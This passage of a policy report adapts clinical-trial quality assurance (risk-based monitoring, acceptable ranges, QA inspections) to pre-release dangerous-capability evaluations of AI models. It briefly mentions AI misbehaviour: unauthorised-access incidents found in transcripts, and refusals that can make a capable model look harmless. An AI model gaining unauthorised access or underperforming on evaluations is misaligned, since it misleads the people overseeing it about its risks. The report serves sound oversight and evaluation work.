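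The 1.1% excludes data that nobody had entered. Sites added 7.5% of adverse events, such as side effects, within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have added some of these events anyway, for instance because a laboratory result arrived late, but a monitor reading the medical records probably prompted others.

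Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from audits at eight companies. About 11% concerned source data verification, in which a monitor compares the reported numbers with the original records. Another 39% concerned source data review, in which a monitor reads the records to see whether staff followed the protocol. Review is more useful than verification because it shows what happened to the patient.

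A more recent trial, I-SPY COVID, provided an unplanned test of the same question. It tested drugs on 1,111 people with severe COVID-19, and no monitors visited during enrollment. Doctors filled in a short daily checklist of likely complications, and committees reviewed the data centrally. One of the funders later insisted on extensive source data verification, which covered 333 patients. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this verification changed 1,234 of 340,532 entries, or 0.36%. It moved the date of recovery in nine cases and added two adverse events, but did not change any of the trial's conclusions. It took 61,073 hours of work and cost $6.1 million, almost $5,000 for each changed entry. The people who ran the trial also did this analysis, and a trial with less careful data collection might have contained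 more errors.

In an AI evaluation, software generates the transcripts and usually the scores, so copying errors should be even rarer. Comparing scores entry by entry would therefore be an even poorer use of an inspector's time.

### The method, step by step

According to *Monitoring in practice*, American and European regulators began promoting a risk-based approach in 2013, and ICH added it to GCP in 2016. ICH adopted the current version of GCP on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the EU on 23 July, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

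Suppose a company tests a heart drug on 3,000 patients for a year and counts how many die or go into hospital. Under the guideline, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The company identifies the factors that are critical to quality, which means those likely to have a real effect on the patients' rights, safety and well-being or on the reliability of the results. Losing touch with patients is critical, because some of them may have died. A few missing heights are not.
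2. It assesses each risk by how likely the problem is, whether anybody would notice it and how much harm it would do. The OECD recommends the same three considerations for scheduling GLP inspections.
3. Before the trial starts, it sets acceptable ranges for some of the critical factors. It might decide that it can lose touch with at most 5% of the patients, or 150 people. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Acceptable Ranges and Good Clinical Practice* (2025) gives other examples, including patients who stop treatment early, storage temperatures and the timing of visits.
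4. Its staff monitor the data from all the sites centrally. A statistician who sees that one site has recorded almost the same blood pressure for every patient can send a monitor there.
5. If a figure leaves its range, the company works out whether the trial has a systemic problem and whether to act. When a breach of the rules could seriously affect patients or results, it looks for the root cause, corrects it and confirms that the correction worked.
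6. It describes important problems in the trial report, including any breached range and what it did in response. It also notifies the regulator or the ethics committee of the most serious breaches, as the law requires.

The sponsor also sets the criteria for which deviations from the protocol count as important. In a GLP study, the study director has to assess every deviation, even a blood sample taken a day late. Concentrating on the few dangerous deviations makes sense in a trial with thousands of hospital visits, because they could otherwise be overlooked among the many small ones.

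Acceptable ranges, also called quality tolerance limits, have spread quickly. Applied Clinical Trials' *Quality Tolerance Limits an Updated View of Industry Trends* reports that 37.7% of new studies on one software company's platform used them in 2022, and 58.1% did in 2023.

A range works only if everyone measures it the same way. *Ensuring trial conduct is consistent with trial design* gives the example of a plan to verify 20% of the data on secondary outcomes. One monitor might take this to mean checking every secondary outcome for 20% of the patients, while another might take it to mean checking 20% of the outcomes.

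### Who does the checking

Under the FDA's rules, a GLP laboratory's QA unit inspects every study. ICH has no equivalent requirement, and its section on audits begins "When performed". Monitors do most of the checking. They must not take part in treating patients at the site they check, but they work for the sponsor, and ICH classes their work as quality control. If a sponsor commissions an audit, it must choose auditors who are independent of the trial. As under GLP, regulators do not routinely ask for the auditors' reports.

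This lighter system depends on people outside the drug company that sponsors the trial. An ethics committee reviews the trial before it begins, and the investigators keep the patients' original records. ICH says that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data in the electronic forms, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". A sponsor that altered a blood pressure reading would therefore risk an investigator noticing that it differed from the original record. An AI developer usually has exclusive control of its transcripts, unless it deposits a copy with an outside company.

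### Does lighter checking miss more?

Three experiments randomly assigned trial sites to lighter or heavier checking.

The first was ADAMON, which Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. It covered 213 sites in 11 academic trials of low or intermediate risk. At some sites, monitors verified every entry for every patient. At the others, they checked every patient's consent but verified other key data for only a sample of patients, at least 20% or 50% depending on the site. Independent auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients and counted the major problems that remained. Lighter checking was not worse than heavier checking by more than a margin set in advance, and heavier checking took 2.7 times as long at the sites.

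The auditors found at least one major problem in 61.6% of the patients' files, compared with the 5 to 10% the researchers had expected. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame complicated and ambiguous trial protocols, and point out that monitoring cannot repair a badly designed trial.

The French study OPTIMON was less reassuring. Its details appear in a doctoral thesis by Klatte, which reproduces a systematic review of monitoring methods. OPTIMON assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to lighter or full checking and analysed 759 participants. Major problems remained for 40% of participants under lighter checking and 34% under full checking, and the researchers could not show that the lighter approach was good enough. The largest gap was in major eligibility errors, which affected 12% of participants under lighter checking and 6% under full checking.

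Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a summary of the same review, combines the two studies. The risk of a remaining major problem was 1.03 times as high with lighter checking (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane is "moderately certain" that lighter checking is not inferior. That seems slightly generous, because the two studies point in opposite directions and the interval includes a one-third increase in participants with major problems.

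The third experiment took place within START, a large HIV trial. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, assigned 99 sites to a yearly visit from monitors and 97 to none. All the sites had central monitoring and checked their own work twice a year.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | Lighter checking | Heavier checking |
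|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Patients with a major problem left at the final audit | 59.2% | 64.2% |
| OPTIMON | Participants with a major problem left after monitoring | 40% | 34% |
| START | Participants with a major problem that somebody found | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The START figures should be read differently from the other two because no independent auditor went to every site afterwards. The higher figure probably means that visitors found problems that went unnoticed elsewhere. The visitors found no fraud. The visits cost just over $2 million, or about $37,000 for each extra participant with a known problem, and Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

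Central monitoring can also help a sponsor decide where to send its monitors. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in which monitors visited 12 sites with suspicious statistics and found problems at 11. They also visited nine other sites, some of which local staff had thought might be in trouble, and found problems at only two. A larger British study, TEMPER, compared 42 pairs of visits. According to Klatte, monitors found new major problems at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these findings were about patients who should have signed a new consent form after a minor update. Without those findings, the figures were 86% and 60%.

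Together, the experiments support cutting back on routine comparisons of entries when somebody is watching the combined data. They provide much less support for eliminating visits, and none for reducing checks on high-risk trials, which ADAMON excluded.

### Three acceptable ranges for an AI release

Suppose a developer is testing checkpoint 0914 for dangerous capabilities before release. The team chooses three factors that could make a capable model look harmless and sets a range for each before the first run. The ranges below are invented for illustration.

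| Critical factor | Acceptable range | Automatic signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tools work | Tool errors end at most 3% of the runs in a test | Software counts the errors after every 200 runs and sends an early warning at 2% | Pause the test, find the cause and repeat the affected runs |
| The model attempts the task | The model refuses in at most 2% of runs | An AI checker searches each new transcript for refusals | Repeat the test with a variant of the model that refuses less |
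| The grading is accurate | People overturn at most 4 of 100 grades | Software picks 100 runs a day for people to regrade and compares the results | Correct the grader and regrade every run |

The limit is 3% because losing 3% of runs can lower the score by at most three percentage points if the team counts lost runs as failures. The team therefore also agrees to repeat all lost runs if the score is three points or less below a danger threshold.

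Some factors don't suit a range. Even one run on the wrong checkpoint, for example, is too many.

One test uses the earlier set of 200 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The software runs every puzzle once before starting the next round. After three rounds, tool errors have ended 13 of the 600 runs, or 2.2%. This sets off the early warning, and the evaluation lead asks an engineer to investigate. After five rounds, the total is 34 of 1,000, or 3.4%, and the lead pauses the test.

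The engineer finds that 30 of the 34 errors come from 40 puzzles that involve a web server. The model has attempted these puzzles 200 times in total, so it has lost 15% of those runs to the errors. A software update had cut the time allowed for each command from ten minutes to two. The slow commands mostly came late in a run, when the model was close to a solution, so the fault was removing runs that would probably have succeeded.

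The lead records a deviation and has the engineer restore the ten-minute limit. The team then repeats all 200 runs on the 40 puzzles, because the shorter limit may also have hampered the runs that finished. The model now passes 70 of these runs instead of 44, and its score for the first five rounds rises from 28.4% to 31.0%. To prevent a recurrence, staff will test a slow command after every software update.

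After the remaining five rounds, the final score is 31%. The system card reports that tool errors exceeded the limit, explains why, and gives the pass rate on the 40 puzzles before and after the repair (22% and 35%). A QA inspector confirms that the team set the limit before the first run and that the original 200 transcripts are still in the archive. The inspector's check would matter even more if the second attempt had made the model look safer, because a team could otherwise use small faults as an excuse to repeat any test whose result it disliked.

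### Ways the method can fail

Managers can skew risk ratings here as they can in GLP, and they can also set a range so wide that nothing falls outside it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Defining Quality Tolerance Limits and Key Risk Indicators That Detect Risks* points out that the duty to report breaches discourages sponsors from choosing sensitive limits, which give more false alarms. One remedy is a secondary limit at 50 to 75% of the main one, which the sponsor doesn't have to report. The 2% warning in the puzzle test works this way. The QA unit should also approve the main ranges in advance, and the developer should publish them so that outsiders can see whether they were lax.

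Honest risk ratings can be wrong too. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies at a hospital in Basel and found that those rated high-risk tended to have fewer problems. Perhaps their staff were more careful because they knew the risks. Even so, using the ratings to predict where monitors would find the most problems would have given the wrong answer. The monitors also worried that they would miss systematic errors with so few visits.

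Rare but severe errors are a more fundamental difficulty because a single one barely changes an error rate. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or 0.002%. No sensible acceptable range for an error rate would have caught them. ADAMON raises a similar concern. Where sites had failed to report a serious adverse event on time, they never reported it at all in 31% of cases under lighter checking (50 of 162), compared with 18% under full checking (23 of 128). These numbers are small, but an unreported serious event can matter more to patients than dozens of misdated signatures. For dangers of this kind, an AI developer needs to search every transcript rather than rely on an acceptable range.

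The biggest obstacle to copying GCP is that AI developers have no ethics committees to satisfy and, in most places, no regulator that must accept their results before release. A developer that copied GCP's optional audits without these outside checks would give up the most independent check it could have on its work. It would do better to use acceptable ranges for all its tests and still have the QA unit inspect each evaluation that could decide a release. It could also report every breach of those ranges to an embedded outside assessor on the day it happens, before anyone knows whether the final score will be favorable.

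## Cost and speed for frequent model releases

Laboratories have worked under GLP for almost 50 years, but there are few public figures on what it costs them. The FDA regularly estimates the hours spent on paperwork, but not other costs. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) assumes that 300 laboratories write 18,075 study reports a year and spend about 1.3 million hours on the records and reports that GLP requires, or about 72 hours a study. The QA unit accounts for about 16 of those 72 hours (22%).

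These estimates are rough. The FDA based them on its own experience and informal conversations with the people affected, and in 2023 it kept the previous figures. The same totals appeared in an April 2026 notice, according to PRIA's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026). The estimates leave out the time technicians spend dosing and weighing animals, so the 22% is not the QA unit's share of a laboratory's staff. There seems to be no reliable public figure for that share.

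### The FDA's plan for a fuller quality system

In 2016 the FDA proposed that every GLP laboratory run a complete quality system, with more standard operating procedures, periodic reviews by managers and more duties for the QA unit. *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), an analysis of the plan's economic impact, put the extra cost at $51.9 million a year, with a range of $34.4 million to $69.3 million. That range averages about $15,700 to $31,600 for each of 2,193 sponsors. The upper estimate for yearly paperwork is exactly double the lower one, which suggests that the FDA had little data on how much the cost would vary.

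The FDA lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, so it summarised comments from people who wanted the rules revised. It argued that the existing rules were outdated, especially for studies at several sites, and that some of them still required paper records. As background, the analysis reports that the FDA classified the results of 40 to 81 GLP inspections a year between 2007 and 2012 and found serious non-compliance in 2 to 12% of them. In 2012, 54 of the 101 citations concerned organisation and personnel, a category that includes managers, study directors and QA units failing to do their jobs. That is a fair reason to give managers clearer duties. The analysis also refers to an "increasing trend" in misconduct, but the rate of serious non-compliance shows no such trend, as it was 12% in 2009 and 2% in 2012.

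Brennan (2017) reported in *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* that drug companies liked parts of the plan but disliked the extra procedures. Celgene opposed extending GLP to dose-finding studies and early screening tests, saying this could slow approvals without adding value. Novartis saw no need for QA staff to review every SOP that applied to a study, since QA staff inspect only some of the study's phases. The trade group BIO (2017) objected that the plan gave overlapping duties to managers, sponsors, scientists and QA units, which would make it harder to tell who was accountable. These companies would have had to pay for the changes, but the FDA itself makes the same argument as BIO to justify having a single study director.

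The proposal never became a rule. The *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, set August 2026 as the target for a new version to replace it. RAPS reported on 14 August 2026 that the department's latest agenda still included the plan. The FDA does not appear to have published the new version yet. Agencies often miss these target dates, sometimes by years, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026).

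### How often developers release models

The hypothetical sweetener study involves 90 days of dosing, and a rat study of whether a chemical causes cancer takes about two years. AI developers work much faster. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

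No comparable figures for 2026 seem to be public, but release dates give some idea of the pace. The table counts the major releases mentioned in system cards and outside reviews. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places the last Anthropic release in the week of 12 November.

| Developer | Major releases in 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | At least 6 |
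| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | At least 3 |

Both counts are minimums, and they leave out smaller models and updates. If a laboratory had started a 90-day study of a sweetener in rats on 3 September, when OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card, it would still have been dosing the rats when GPT-6.2 came out.

Developers can gain time by starting evaluations during training. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, though it named no partners and gave no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Testing an early checkpoint can reveal a broken grader or a misconfigured network while there is still time to fix it. The scores apply only to that checkpoint, because further training may add abilities.

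### How many inspectors a developer needs

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example runs 480 evaluations a year for 12 releases. Suppose an inspection takes 16 hours, checking a report takes 4 hours, and an inspector works 1,600 hours a year. The basic schedule of 108 inspections takes 1,728 hours, and checking 480 reports takes 1,920 hours. The total is 3,648 hours a year, which requires about 2.3 inspectors.

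The first row of the table shows this schedule. In the second row, inspectors visit each of the 60 most important evaluations six times instead of once. In the third, they inspect all 480 evaluations once and the eight facility areas once a year.

| Schedule | Inspections a year | People, at 16 hours an inspection | People, at 48 hours an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 108 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
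| Six visits to each important evaluation | 408 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Every evaluation | 488 | 6.1 | 15.8 |

The staffing estimate depends heavily on how many hours each inspection is assumed to take. If inspections take three times as long, inspecting every evaluation requires almost 16 people instead of 6. Inspecting an uplift trial with 60 volunteers could easily take 48 hours, while inspecting a set of multiple-choice questions might take only two or three. Even so, 16 salaries are a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

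The QA unit may also be the smaller part of the cost. If each AI evaluation took the 72 hours of paperwork that the FDA estimates for a laboratory study, 480 evaluations would take about 34,600 hours, or the full-time work of 22 people. About five of them would do QA, and the other 17 would mostly be researchers writing plans, keeping records and drafting reports. An AI company's software can do much of this work because it already logs every run, but somebody still has to write down why a run was excluded.

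### Why delay may cost more than salaries

A yearly average doesn't show the rush before each release. Suppose all 40 reports on a new model, which take 160 hours to check, reach the QA unit on the day testing ends. The 2.3 inspectors, who have enough time over a whole year, would need almost nine working days, and 6.1 inspectors would need more than three. If the developer has allowed only two weeks for testing, its managers would find nine more days hard to accept.

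Suppose each day's delay costs the company $2 million in lost sales. A delay of nine working days, or 11 days including a weekend, would then cost $22 million for one release. Employing 2.3 inspectors for a year would cost about $0.9 million at $400,000 each. Managers would therefore do better to hire more inspectors than they need on average, or to train researchers to help in busy weeks, than to let a queue build up.

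The timing of an inspection can matter more than the number of inspectors. If an inspector finds that a three-day test ran with the wrong settings, the team needs another three days to repeat it, and extra inspectors can't shorten that delay. Finding the mistake before the first run would have taken an hour.

Delay also puts pressure on the inspectors. An inspector who finds a fault on the evening before a launch knows that reporting it could delay the launch, and may be tempted to call it minor. Keeping the launch date provisional until the unit has checked the most important evaluations would help, because the inspector would then not appear to be causing the delay.

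### Which checks can wait until after release

Only some of the 40 reports need checking before launch. With 60 important evaluations spread over 12 releases, about five could determine whether a given model goes on sale. Checking those five reports takes 20 hours, or little more than a working day for 2.3 inspectors. The unit could check the rest as they arrive or after release. The table shows how the developer can claim more as the unit completes its checks.

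| Stage | What QA staff check | What the developer may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final checkpoint is ready | Shared testing software, isolated networks, log storage and general plans | The testing process was in order on the day of the inspection |
| Just before the first run | The signed plan, the checkpoint's fingerprint, the settings and the internet connection | The team planned the test in advance. It can't yet claim anything about the model |
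| During testing | The first transcripts, excluded runs and any breach of an acceptable range | Provisional results, labelled as provisional |
| After the last run, before release | The reports that could decide the release, traced back to the transcripts | These reports match their records |
| After release | The remaining reports and larger samples of transcripts | The same for the other reports, with the date of each check |

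One simple rule could be to complete a check before release if its failure could change the decision to release the model, and to let the other checks wait. The developer should list which checks must come first before it sees any scores, then give an evaluation higher priority if its result is surprising. For example, if a routine set of chemistry questions usually gives scores near 40% and the new model scores 65%, that result may now affect the release decision, so the unit should check it before launch.

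GLP offers a limited precedent for postponing a check. In the 1980s the FDA proposed letting laboratories do the full analysis of a test substance after the first toxicity tests, as Citeline reported in *FDA Good Lab Practice Proposed Reg Revision Allows Product Characterization*. A company could then avoid paying to analyze a chemical that had already proved too toxic to sell. If the later analysis found a problem, the company lost only a study, because nobody was consuming the product yet. Postponing a check on an AI model until after release is riskier, because millions of people can be using the model by the time the check finds a problem.

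How much that matters depends on whether the developer can change or withdraw the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it within hours. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so all the safety-relevant checks need to be done before release.

A system card should mark every result that the QA unit has not yet checked and give a deadline for checking it, perhaps 30 days after release. Without a deadline, the unit would start on the next model and might never finish the old checks. If the unit finds an error after release, the developer should publish both the old and the new figures and have the people who approved the release reconsider their decision.

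### Small updates

Developers also change models between major releases. They might give a model a new tool, alter the instructions it receives before each conversation, or retrain it slightly to make it more polite. Repeating 40 evaluations after every change would be wasteful, but a small change can have a large effect. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it has a tool that runs code.

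QA staff, who aren't supposed to judge which changes matter, can check whether the developer followed a rule that its experts wrote in advance. The rule might require the five most important evaluations after any retraining, the hacking and sabotage tests after any new tool is added, and only a short routine test after a change to the model's tone.

The rule should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update. Suppose a rise of three points on a hacking test triggers a full evaluation, and each of ten updates adds two points. The second update would trigger an evaluation under this rule, but if each update were compared only with the previous one, the model would gain 20 points without triggering any.

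Until a new evaluation takes place, the developer may claim only that it tested the earlier version and that its rule did not require another test. The statement should name the version tested, to avoid disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think.

### Models used only inside the company

A company that keeps a chemical in its own laboratory has no application to submit, so its tests fall outside the FDA's rules. The equivalent gap in coverage is more serious in AI, because developers use their models internally before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards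 have not been deployed". These are judgments, not measurements, but outsiders have little other evidence.

For a model used inside the company, the QA unit should finish its checks before the model gets more access, whether or not it ever goes on sale. A few testers could first use the model on isolated computers. The QA unit would check the sabotage and hacking evaluations before other staff use the model for ordinary work. The unit would check them again before the model runs for days without supervision or changes the company's own code. Each step would need its own short QA statement.

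There may be no system card in which to publish these statements, so they should go to the board and to any outside assessor with enough access to verify them. OpenAI's outside assessors may not have enough access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the company's agreements with four organisations but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

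Checking internal models could slow research down. A company that uses a model to build its next one may regard a week without it as a serious loss, and customers will not see the benefit of the checks. The isolated first stage reduces this problem because some work can continue while the unit finishes its checks.

### Evaluations that keep changing

Toxicologists can use the same basic method for decades, but AI evaluators have to replace a test when models get nearly every question right, when the questions leak onto the internet, or when somebody finds a better way to bring out an ability. A QA system that made such changes difficult would do harm, because the company would keep using tests that were no longer informative.

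But each change needs checking. The basic schedule has inspectors examine ten shared processes four times a year. If the software behind each process changes every month and an inspector examines every change, process inspections rise from 40 to 120 a year. At 16 hours per inspection, the unit then needs about 3.1 people instead of 2.3. This seems affordable, and software could check the smallest changes by running a fixed set of old transcripts through the new grader and listing any grades that differ.

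Scores from different versions of a test are harder to compare. Suppose last month's model scored 31% on the old version of a hacking test and this month's scores 24% on a new version. The new model may be weaker, or the new test may be harder. If the old model scores 15% on the new test, the new model is probably stronger. These extra runs take computing time, so the developer could reserve them for the tests used to decide releases. For other tests, it should report both scores without claiming that the model has improved or declined.

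For each release, the team could freeze the version of every test when the evaluation lead signs the plan, while researchers keep improving the next version. If they discover during testing that the frozen version misses a dangerous ability, they should also run the improved version and report both results.

### The burden on small developers

Some costs of a QA system hardly depend on a company's size. The FDA expected its 2016 proposal to make each laboratory write ten new standard operating procedures and revise twelve, at a cost of roughly $17,000 to $40,000. It also estimated that, among makers of dental equipment, the average yearly cost per sponsor would be 1.87 to 8.94% of annual sales for firms with fewer than ten workers and 0.04% or less for those with 100 or more. The higher figures may be exaggerated, because the FDA did not know how many of the smallest firms ran studies covered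 by the proposal and assumed that they would pay as much as an average sponsor.

The same would happen in AI. Suppose a company of 15 people releases one model a year and runs 40 evaluations on it. Inspecting them all, checking the reports and visiting four facility areas would take 864 hours, or 0.54 of a full-time job, which is equivalent to 3.6% of its staff. If the larger developer employs 3,000 people, its 6.1 inspectors make up 0.2% of its staff.

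Large companies could therefore support strict rules partly because smaller competitors would find them harder to follow. The best protection against this is to base each company's duties on what its model can do. A small company whose model is far too weak to help with a cyberattack could run a few screening tests and keep its records. If its model were as capable as the leading ones, it would need the full checks, because the model could do as much damage. It could share an outside QA unit with other small developers, and regulators could publish standard plans and SOPs so that companies did not have to write their own.

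### Better tests or better checks

The strongest objection to a QA unit is that its paperwork takes time researchers could spend improving tests. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions remain about the state of the science as well as the independence of outside evaluators. A QA unit does not improve the science. If a developer can afford only one more person and its hacking test badly underestimates what its models can do, it should probably hire someone good at elicitation.

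Procedures also tend to accumulate, because a form is added after each mistake and nobody is responsible for removing it. A developer could limit this by having the QA unit record how long each check takes and what it finds. If a check has found nothing in 200 evaluations and a mistake at that step would do little harm, managers could reduce it to an occasional random inspection.

An unchecked result can also be very expensive if it turns out to be wrong. When confidence in IBT collapsed, the reviews of more than 200 pesticides came into question, according to Seaton, and manufacturers paid to retest many of them. Similarly, a fault in shared grading software could force an AI developer to repeat a year's tests.

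Nobody has good enough data to say how often a QA unit would prevent such a loss. At $400,000 a person, the 6.1 inspectors who check every evaluation would cost about $2.4 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one $25 million mistake every ten years, which seems a modest requirement for a company that could lose $22 million from an 11-day delay. This calculation includes only the company's own losses. If a wrong result lets a dangerous model onto the market, most of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on checking.
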